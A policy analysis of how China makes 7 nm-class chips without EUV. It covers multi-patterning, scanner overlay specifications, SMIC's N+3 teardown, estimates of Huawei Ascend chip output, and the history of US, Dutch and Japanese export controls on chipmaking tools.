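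If the fab uses those spacers as mandrels and repeats the process, the pitch halves again to 20 nm. This is self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). Starting from the immersion limit of 76 nm, SADP can reach 38 nm and SAQP 19 nm.

The spacing now depends on the thickness of a film, which atomic layer deposition (ALD) can control to a fraction of a nanometre. A 20 nm spacer takes about 200 cycles. The etching must be just as uniform. If the etcher leaves the mandrels 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, the gaps between spacers alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm, a fault known as pitch walking.

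Spacers can only produce regular rows of parallel lines, and each spacer forms a closed loop around its mandrel. To cut the loops into separate wires of the right length, the fab must print at least one more pattern, aligned with the lines. In 2015, *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* rated spacer methods as moderately expensive but restrictive for designers, three rounds of litho-etch as expensive and prone to overlay error, and EUV as very expensive and slow.

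The table counts the steps for a single layer in a simple version of each method. Real processes often need more than one cut.

| Method | Finest pitch | Exposures | Spacer films | Etching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 76 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Litho-etch, twice | 38 nm | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| SADP with one cut | 38 nm | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| SAQP with one cut | 19 nm | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Moving from self-aligned double patterning (SADP) to self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) hardly changes the number of exposures, but it doubles deposition and increases etching by more than half. A fab that lacks atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools or precise etchers can therefore fail to make 7 nm chips even if it has spare scanners. Engineers also take extra measurements, checking line widths after each spacer step and alignment after each exposure. An error in the first mandrels carries through to all the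 lines formed from them.

### Why overlay decides which scanners will do

Every cut and repeated exposure has to line up with a pattern already on the wafer, so a fab needs scanners with small overlay (alignment) errors. According to Bart Paarhuis of ASML, quoted in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips (Raaijmakers 2021), features in neighbouring layers touch over a smaller area when these errors are too large. This raises electrical resistance, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy. If the error is larger still, a via can miss its wire or touch the wrong one.

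Overlay is hard to control because the lens, frame and wafer all flex slightly, and earlier processing has already stretched the wafer. Before each exposure, the scanner measures alignment marks across the wafer and calculates how to shift and distort the image to fit. ASML's NXT:2050i measures 55 marks per wafer, up from 28 on the previous model. More marks help because the distortion varies across the wafer. *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021) notes that a few sampling points leave appreciable uncertainty about the areas between them, and proposes targets small enough to fit in many more places.

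Even the thin foil that keeps dust off the mask shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm, because it bends as the mask accelerates, and ASML had to write software to correct for this. Paarhuis says the company could make its scanners faster by measuring less, but that overlay would get worse and customers don't want that.

Manufacturers quote overlay in different ways, which makes their numbers easy to misread:

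- Same-machine overlay is the error when one scanner prints both layers with the wafer on the same table, or chuck. ASML tests it by printing a grid of 49 marks in each exposure field, printing the next layer and comparing the positions.
- Matched-machine overlay is the error when different scanners print the two layers. It is larger, because no two machines distort the image in quite the same way.
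- On-product overlay is the error on real chips, after deposition, etching and heat have distorted the wafer.

According to *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (Shilov, 2018), a 7 nm process could tolerate 3.5 nm of overlay error (misalignment between chip layers) on product, which left 2.5 nm for the scanner. At 5 nm, the limits were 2.4 nm and 1.9 nm. These thresholds are approximate, since an industry roadmap, IRDS (2021), lists a looser limit of 3.0 nm at the 5 nm node.

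Multi-patterning makes a given alignment error more harmful. If two exposures each align to the layer below with an independent error of up to 2.5 nm, their error relative to each other can reach about 3.5 nm, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. That is more than a sixth of the gap in a pattern with 20 nm gaps.

### The scanners compared

ASML's immersion models all use the same wavelength and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so they all have a resolution of 38 to 40 nm. An export control based on resolution alone would therefore cover all of them or none, even though they differ in overlay and speed.

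| Scanner | Same-machine overlay | Matched-machine overlay | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1965Ci, sister model of the 1970i | 2.5 nm | 4.5 nm | about 250 |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | 275 |
| ASML NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | about 1.9 nm | 275 |
| ASML NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | 1.5 nm | 295 |
| ASML NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | about 295 |
| Nikon NSR-S625E | 1.7 nm | 2.5 nm | 280 |
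| Nikon NSR-S636E | – | 2.1 nm | 280 |

The 1980Di meets ASML's 2018 requirements for 7 nm even when a fab prints two layers on different machines. The older TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci meets them only if the same machine prints both layers. The 1980Di has the same restriction at 5 nm, while the 2000i and its successors are less restricted.

A fab can work within that restriction by sending each wafer back to the same scanner, and the same chuck, for every critical layer. Wafers then queue for one machine even when others are free, and a breakdown delays them all. An older scanner's weaker overlay therefore reduces the fab's output but doesn't prevent it from running the finer process. This makes overlay an awkward criterion for export controls. The Dutch government has required export licences for the 2000i and later models since 2023, and extended the requirement to the 1970i and 1980i in September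 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

A scanner can also perform better than its model number suggests. When ASML (2015) launched the 1980Di, it said every 1970Ci already in a fab could be upgraded to the new model's performance. A later variant, the 1980Fi, processes 330 wafers an hour with the same 2.5 nm matched overlay. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes it as a machine for "mid-critical" layers, though its overlay matches the figure ASML gives for 7 nm.

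Nikon's scanners have specifications close to ASML's. The figures in Nikon's *Lineup* put the S636E between ASML's 1980Di and 2050i, and Nikon sells the S625E for middle-critical layers, much as ASML sells the 1980Fi. But in *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, writes that Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs although they are as good as ASML's. If so, the data sheets are a poor guide to how easily a Chinese fab could switch suppliers.

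### SMIC's route to 7 nm

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, using an approach that other chipmakers had already developed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, had a 7 nm process before it introduced N7+, its first process to use EUV. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries also designed its first 7 nm process for DUV alone. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) recount this history in *The Lithography Loophole*, a paper for the Washington think tank AEI that argues for tighter controls on immersion scanners.

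SMIC called that process N+1. Its successor, N+2, appeared in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, from heise online, reports that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. The latest version, N+3, is used for the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones.

The best public evidence on N+3 comes from taking apart a Kirin 9030. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) and their colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis cut thin slices through the chip, photographed them with an electron microscope, and compared them with slices of a chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that does use EUV.

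A finished chip doesn't directly show how the fab patterned it, so the team worked backwards from the spacing of its fins. In the processor cores, the distance between groups of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which could have come from an unusual pair of mandrel pitches. A simpler explanation, which also fitted the fins in a nearby block of memory, was that SMIC had printed one pattern at a 128 nm pitch across the whole chip and quartered the pitch to 32 nm.

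The table lists their measurements next to the finest pitch each method allows. Metal 0 is the lowest wiring layer, and higher-numbered layers are further up. For the gates and metal 3, the pitch alone is enough to identify the method.

| Layer in N+3 | Measured pitch | Likely method | Finest pitch for that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 32 nm | SAQP | 19 nm |
| Metal 0 | 32.5 nm | SAQP | 19 nm |
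| Metal 1 | 38 nm | SADP | 38 nm |
| Metal 2 | 40 nm | SADP | 38 nm |
| Metal 3 | 44 nm | Double patterning | 38 nm |
| Gates | 57 nm | Double patterning | 38 nm |
| Metal 4 to 6 | 80–82 nm | One exposure | 76 nm |
| Metal 7 to 11 | 128–148 nm | One exposure | 76 nm |

In N+2, metal 0 had a pitch of about 40 nm, which self-aligned double patterning (SADP) can produce. Shrinking the pitch to 32.5 nm required quadruple patterning. The new pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, though Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into the comparison. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so it doesn't need such fine wires on the front.

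SMIC's N+3 process has an estimated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. Much of the gain came from layout changes that save space without finer printing. SMIC put some contacts directly on top of the transistors, which N6 does not do, and cut the height of its basic circuit block from 252 to 228 nm.

Sources disagree on whether N+3 is a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), an earlier teardown by a specialist firm, classes it as a scaled-up version of SMIC's 7 nm technology and finds it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner's figures are consistent with this, putting N+3 18% below the density of TSMC's N5, which is about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. AEI wrote in April 2026 that SMIC was still developing a 5 nm process, months after phones with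 N+3 chips had gone on sale. "5 nm-class" is therefore a generous label for N+3, and some claims about SMIC's 5 nm process may not be about N+3.

The teardown covers only a few slices of one product, and it shows whether SMIC used double or quadruple patterning but not the wavelength of the light. The case that SMIC used no EUV rests mainly on the Dutch export ban. TechInsights has since reconstructed the complete set of N+3 masks in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, but it sells the details to subscribers, so the number of exposures isn't public.

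Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong and its affiliate HLMC, on the government's instructions.

### What the extra steps cost

AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm logic chip and estimates that a fab without EUV must expose a dozen or so critical layers two, three or four times. For twelve layers, that means 24 to 48 exposures instead of 12. The actual difference is somewhat smaller, because EUV fabs also expose some of their finest layers more than once. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) concluded that chipmakers would go on using multi-patterning alongside EUV.

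Splitting a layer into several exposures and etches takes more scanner time and also creates more chances for defects. If the fab catches a misaligned exposure before etching, workers can cheaply strip the resist and print the pattern again, but once the etcher has cut the pattern, the error is permanent. The fab therefore has to measure overlay after each exposure. Each wafer also passes through more chambers, any of which can leave a particle on it.

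The Kirin 9030 shows signs of this difficulty. Ahmad and Wagner found that its metal 0 trenches taper more towards the bottom than those of the layers above, and that barrier material has collected where the trench ends. Some of the taper is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without voids. They attribute the rest to the tight pitch and the trench's greater depth relative to its width.

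Published yield estimates are low. AEI cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, at a cost 40 to 50% above TSMC's, while industry insiders estimate 40% for advanced Chinese chips in general. Both estimates come from outside SMIC, and neither separates the effect of multi-patterning from the effects of missing inspection tools and SMIC's shorter experience.

The effect on the finished product is also hard to isolate. In Ahmad and Wagner's tests, Huawei's fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple's chip is made on a newer TSMC process, but Huawei's core design is also several generations behind, so lithography explains only part of the gap.

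### How near the limit is

David Dai of the broker Bernstein says China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools, according to an article from The Economist that the Hindustan Times carried in December 2026.

The measurements of N+3 show why he might think so. Metal 1 is already at the minimum pitch for double patterning, and metal 2 is 2 nm above it. Metal 4 to 6 are almost at the minimum for a single exposure. If SMIC shrinks any of these layers noticeably, it has to make that layer with a more complicated method. Until now it could shrink several layers by a few nanometres each without changing how it made them.

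But the next step is physically possible, since quadruple patterning can in principle reach a pitch of 19 nm, far below anything in N+3. An article on the industry website SemiWiki argues that chipmakers without EUV could still make wiring down to a pitch of about 25 nm. ITRS (2015) listed quadruple-patterned immersion among the options for half-pitches down to 11 nm (a 22 nm pitch), with eightfold patterning below that.

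Ahmad and Wagner outline what N+4, a successor to SMIC's N+3 process, would involve. SMIC would cut the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm, as Intel once did without EUV, and tighten metal 2 to about 35 nm and metal 1 to 36 nm. Both wiring layers would then need quadruple patterning. N+4 would be roughly as dense as TSMC's N5, which went into production in 2020. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible alone, but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error. A further generation could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer and relax the pitches on the front, but this would require several new and difficult process steps.

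Dai's claim is therefore best read as a judgement about what is commercially worthwhile. It would be wrong if SMIC released a chip with metal 1 and metal 2 pitches both well below 38 nm. A teardown could check this within weeks of a phone containing the chip going on sale.

Huawei's plans suggest that it expects little from finer printing. Its roadmap relies on LogicFolding, a method of splitting one circuit between stacked chips to shorten the wires. Its target is 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, counting every layer in the stack. Counted the same way, a chip that AMD planned for 2026 reaches 460 million. @lithos_graphein expects the chips that China can make with its present scanners to become obsolete as other manufacturers advance, and concludes that time favours Washington.

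That argument applies mainly to logic chips. IRDS notes that flash memory's relatively large features don't need finer lithography, so a limit on what Chinese scanners can print does little to hold back a NAND maker such as YMTC.

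## Estimating how many chips the installed machines can make

SMIC may be close to the finest lines its scanners can print economically, but it could still print the same lines on many more wafers. The number of advanced chips that a stock of scanners can make in a year is

chips = scanners × wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × availability × share of scanner time spent on advanced chips ÷ immersion exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

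A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Most of Huawei's current AI processors, the Ascend series, combine two dies. Availability here accounts for all lost time, including repairs, queues and test wafers.

### AEI's ceiling, and a more cautious version

AEI made part of this estimate in April 2026. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and Chinese firms accounted for about 70% of its DUV sales, so AEI estimated that they bought about 90 of the machines. One machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour makes 2.4 million exposures a year, and 90 machines make 217 million. AEI says that could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers.

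AEI doesn't give the number of exposures per wafer behind that phrase. If all 80 or so lithography steps in a 7 nm chip needed an immersion scanner, 217 million exposures would be enough for 2.7 million wafers. In practice, fabs print the coarser layers on cheaper machines.

A better estimate of the exposures each wafer needs comes from counting masks, since each mask means an exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV chipmaking tools* cites a comparison in which SMIC's 7 nm process needs about 19 multi-patterning masks from the transistors up to the second wiring layer, against about 10 for a TSMC process with EUV. The fine wiring above that layer, with its vias, probably adds at least ten more. The total therefore lies between 30 and 80, and 50 is a reasonable middle value.

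No scanner runs all year. ASML says its latest immersion machines have exposed more than 6,000 wafers in a day, or 250 an hour, which is about 85% of the rated speed of a 2050i. A Chinese fab that sends wafers back to the same scanner for every critical layer will do worse. A machine rated at 275 wafers an hour and available 60% of the time makes about 1.45 million wafer exposures a year.

With those two changes, the 90 machines could still process 2.6 million wafers a year, so AEI's phrase still holds, but only if all 90 make nothing except 7 nm chips.

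The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the whole fleet in Chinese fabs is at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. That figure almost certainly covers only immersion machines, because ASML sold China more than 180 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024. With the same cautious inputs, 340 scanners make 491 million exposures a year, enough for 9.8 million wafers, or about 820,000 a month.

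### How much of the fleet makes advanced chips

Chinese fabs process far fewer than 820,000 advanced wafers a month. Nobody publishes the share of scanner time that goes to advanced chips, but it can be inferred from estimates of wafer capacity. Two sources differ by a factor of two or three. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* puts current output below 20,000 wafers, presumably a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calls that estimate conservative.

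| Advanced wafers a month | Source | Scanners needed | Share of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Nikkei Asia, upper limit of current output | 8 | 2% |
| 45,000 | Patel and colleagues, SMIC at end of 2025 | 19 | 5% |
| 60,000 | Patel and colleagues, SMIC in 2026 | 25 | 7% |
| 100,000 | Nikkei Asia, target within one to two years | 42 | 12% |
| 600,000 | Nikkei Asia, most ambitious target for 2030 | 249 | 73% |

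A real fab needs more machines than this, since it can't balance the work perfectly. Even so, China has more than enough scanners for its present output. They would become scarce only if it tried to reach the 2030 target, because advanced logic would then need almost three-quarters of the present fleet. A ban on new scanners would therefore have little effect on advanced output in its first year or two, unless other chipmakers refused to give up machines. The effect would be much larger by the end of the decade.

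The two capacity estimates may differ because one counts wafers produced and the other counts wafers that the lines could produce. Outsiders can't easily check, because SMIC doesn't describe any of its plants as advanced. Chinese chipmakers are expanding capacity. In August 2025, TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, and that three new fabs for Huawei's AI chips could together exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, should reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. That forecast came before Washington told American toolmakers in April to stop supplying some of Hua Hong's plants, as described in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut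 Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026).

The other scanners are busy. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and could process 1.117 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That equals about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm, so 60,000 advanced ones would be 12% of the total. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6% of SMIC's wafer revenue, and industrial and automotive chips 19.3%. The AI boom also adds to demand for older chips. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun named power, specialty memory and controller chips as the AI-related products that had beaten the company's expectations, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Hua Hong's sales rose 20% in the same quarter, to $987 million, on similar products, according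 to Feng (2026), *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*.

Memory also takes up a large part of the scanner time. CXMT should reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020, and its newest DRAM needs immersion multi-patterning. That output would occupy about 29 scanners for every ten immersion exposures per wafer. The government could order fabs to move scanner time from car chips and memory to AI chips, but the scanners in CXMT's plants aren't installed alongside the etchers and inspection tools that a 7 nm line needs.

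### From wafers to working chips

Die size affects both how many dies fit on a wafer and the yield. Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power, thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield at SMIC.

Reported yields range from 20% to 40%, and are easier to interpret as defect densities. SemiAnalysis has put SMIC's 7 nm defect density near 0.14, presumably per square centimetre, about double TSMC's on its N5 and N6 processes. Under the random-defect model of yield, that density gives a 39% yield for a 910C die, close to the 40% insiders reported. A density of 0.24 would give 20%.

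| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | 39% | 57% |
| Yield at 0.24 defects per cm² | 20% | 38% |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 8–16 | 27–41 |

Huawei gets about three times as many chips from a wafer by using smaller dies, without any improvement in SMIC's manufacturing. A yield figure is therefore of little use without the die size.

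The 20% figure is also doubtful. It comes partly from reports about the Ascend 910B, a single-die chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* argued that production would make no financial sense at that yield and that the reporter may have misunderstood the source. The financial argument is weaker for a state-backed firm with no alternative. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), drawing on a teardown of a phone chip made on N+3, predicted in March that low yields would rule the process out for data centres. Huawei still used N+3 for the Ascend 950, and in September it said that large systems of these chips had entered large-scale commercial use. This shows that SMIC can make the chip, but not that it does so profitably.

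Lower yield raises the cost of each working die. AEI puts the cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at 40 to 50% above TSMC's. If that figure is per wafer, and 80% of TSMC's dies work but only 40% of SMIC's do, a working SMIC die costs about 2.9 times as much as a TSMC one. If SMIC's yield is 20%, it costs nearly six times as much.

### Which input moves the answer most

If 7% of the fleet's time goes to advanced logic, every wafer made in that time carries Ascend 950 dies, and 48% of the dies work, the formula gives 24 million chips a year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

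| Input | Middle value | Values tried | Million chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fleet on advanced chips | 7% | 2.5% to 12% | 8 to 40 |
| Die size, with yield adjusted | 400 mm² | 665 mm² | 8 |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 50 | 80 to 30 | 15 to 39 |
| Availability | 60% | 45% to 80% | 18 to 31 |
| Yield | 48% | 38% to 57% | 19 to 28 |

The share of the fleet affects the estimate most but has the weakest evidence, and it depends on decisions in Beijing and at the chipmakers rather than on the machines. Yield gets most of the press attention but changes the estimate least over the range of credible values.

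Taking the worst value in every row except die size still leaves about 3 million Ascend 950s a year.

### What Huawei has made

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ fourfold. US officials put the number at 200,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The difference could be explained if the officials counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, but nothing in the published estimates confirms this.

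TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from it in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs. The chips from 2024 and 2025 together contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered almost everything Huawei shipped in those two years, without any from SMIC. AEI says most of the 2025 chips did use TSMC dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. Huawei's shipments up to 2025 are thus poor evidence of how much or how little China's scanners can produce.

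Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same number. AEI's target of 1.6 million for the year counts dies rather than chips, and that many dies would make only 800,000 two-die chips.

Huawei has reported deploying over 1,000 "super-nodes" built from the 910C (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). If each holds 384 chips, like the system Huawei introduced in 2025, that makes at least 384,000 chips. This total easily fits the higher estimate, but Huawei could also have reached it with 200,000 chips in 2025 and the rest by September 2026.

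### Why output is so far below the ceiling

At the yields in the table above, and with the same packaging losses, 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's mix of models need between 5,500 and 9,700 wafers a month. Two to four scanners could expose that many. Even the lowest estimate of advanced capacity is enough, so the reason Huawei doesn't make many more must be something other than lithography.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best-documented limit. An AI processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. China made almost no HBM until this year, so its firms relied on imports. The United States announced its HBM ban on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance on 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues estimated the total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors.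 They expected SMIC to make far more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could equip with memory.

They also predicted that output would fall to around 300,000 in 2026, once the foreign memory stacks ran out and Huawei had to rely on CXMT. Huawei avoided that drop by designing the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950, around slower memory that CXMT already made in quantity. Epoch AI breaks down its 2026 estimate by where the memory comes from.

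| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's smuggling figures are guesses based on unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and it calls the result a scenario. The 950PR is also a limited chip, better suited to processing a question for an AI model, which takes a lot of calculation, than to generating the answer, which needs constant access to memory.

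Demand for the version with HBM far exceeds supply. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Inc. Russia reported in September that Huawei had raised the price by 60% and blamed a shortage of components.

Nikkei Asia's sources say the bottleneck is advanced logic production instead. Both accounts can be right, because officials decide how much capacity each chip designer gets and put Huawei first. Cambricon, Moore Threads and others may therefore lack wafers while Huawei lacks memory. Logic capacity is much tighter if the lower estimate is right. Huawei's AI chips take 9 to 16% of capacity at 60,000 wafers a month, but between a quarter and a half at 20,000, and phones need the same lines. Every 10 million Huawei phones use about 2,600 wafers a month, assuming a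 137 mm² processor and a 70% yield, the figures Epoch AI uses in one example. At 40 million phones a year, phones and AI chips together would take most or all of the 20,000.

The extent to which etching, deposition and inspection tools limit SMIC's output is harder to estimate, because there is no public count of those on its advanced lines. A shortage of them could explain why those lines use so few of the country's scanners. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that the equipment restrictions make rapid expansion difficult. If these tools are the limit, controls on them would take effect sooner than controls on scanners.

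High-bandwidth memory (HBM) should become less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI says that if Huawei pairs more logic with each unit of memory, SMIC's wafer supply could become the bottleneck again.

### Against American-designed chips

Chip counts understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei because Nvidia's chips are far more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI processors in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, Nvidia's shipments come to 23 million and Huawei's to 880,000, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, that share could be as high as 6%.

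The gap is smaller by other measures. Huawei's 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar if it sells for about $20,000, half the price of the B300, as Epoch AI assumed. A 60% price rise would eliminate that match. Huawei's software is also less mature, so users get a smaller share of the chip's rated performance.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents of older Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026 from satellite images. That is about 9% of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make this year.

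Huawei's output would be much lower without foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. That probably explains why the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. A hundredfold rise from Epoch AI's full 2026 count, which includes chips with foreign memory, would take Huawei well past Nvidia's present output.

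Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than Nvidia is making now.

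## What the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict today

The export rules of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan mainly determine how many more scanners, etchers and inspection machines Chinese fabs can buy. The United States began in 2018 by restricting exports to one memory maker and now restricts dozens of types of tool. The Dutch and Japanese lists largely match the American controls on the most advanced machines but leave Chinese fabs much freer to buy other tools.

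### How the rules built up

| In force | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | United States | Puts Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List |
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stops licensing EUV scanners for China |
| December 2020 | United States | Puts SMIC on the Entity List, on milder terms than usual |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of tool for all of China, and every tool for fabs that make advanced chips |
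| January 2023 | All three | Reach an unpublished understanding |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the best immersion scanners and some other tools |
| November 2023 | United States | Adds tools and destinations |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds older immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends its rules to more foreign-made tools, but exempts 33 countries |
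| April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds inspection and measuring tools |
| May 2025 | Japan | Adds ten entries for chipmaking tools |
| November 2025 | EU and Netherlands | Move the best immersion scanners to an EU-wide list |

The Dutch government did not need a new rule to block EUV exports in 2019. EUV scanners were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so ASML needed a licence to export them and officials could stop granting licences. The list's criteria don't cover immersion scanners, as CSIS explained in 2023. Changing the criteria requires every member's consent, and Russia, a member, had made clear that it would veto any reform.

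In October 2022 the United States moved from naming companies to restricting types of tool. CSIS counted 11 types, all used only for advanced chips and with no foreign substitute at the time. BIS would by default refuse any sale of them to a Chinese-owned fab. It said it would review sales case by case for plants in China owned by companies from trusted countries, and soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year permits to keep equipping their plants there.

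For other tools, BIS looked at what each fab made. SMIC sites that had started mass production of 14 nm chips faced a presumption of denial for every American tool, while its 28 nm fabs could still get tools that weren't specific to advanced chips. The same limits applied to components and expert advice. BIS also restricted what American citizens and companies could do to support advanced chip production in China, even when no American goods were involved.

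Many of the 43 comments BIS received objected that the United States was acting alone and that foreign firms would design American parts out of their products. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it was imposing the controls in anticipation of their formal adoption by the Wassenaar members. Because Russia could block their adoption, the United States had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan directly.

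The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an arrangement on export controls in late January 2023. Some officials told CSIS that it was an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, and the three governments kept its terms private, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. CSIS's sources confirmed that it covered advanced lithography and included a commitment to prevent backfilling, which is when Dutch or Japanese firms take over sales that American firms have had to give up.

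Japan published its rules in May 2023. They apply regardless of destination, according to CSIS, which translated them. However, exporters need an individual licence for China and follow a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Of the 23 items the rules cover, 11 are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing and inspection, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*.

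The Dutch government announced its first licence requirement in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), citing national security. The legal basis is Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, according to *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), an order in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette. Article 9 lets a member state restrict goods missing from the EU list for reasons of public security or human rights, so officials don't have to connect a scanner to a weapons programme. CSIS had suggested that the government might rely on Article 4, which concerns weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch decree also lets the minister ban an export outright, but the government chose licences.

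The American rule of October 2023, which took effect that November, added tools and extended the restrictions beyond China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign-made machine normally falls under US rules only if American content exceeds a set share of its value. BIS cut that share to zero for one class of older immersion scanner, including Dutch models, so any American part was enough to bring one under US rules. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licenses for such scanners.

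### The December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools

By late 2024, BIS had found that the Chinese firms that concerned it were still buying tools made abroad with American technology or containing chips that depended on it. It responded with two foreign direct product rules, which sellers had to follow from 31 December.

The equipment rule covers advanced types of tools, including immersion scanners, that the United States already restricted country-wide. It applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the tool is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

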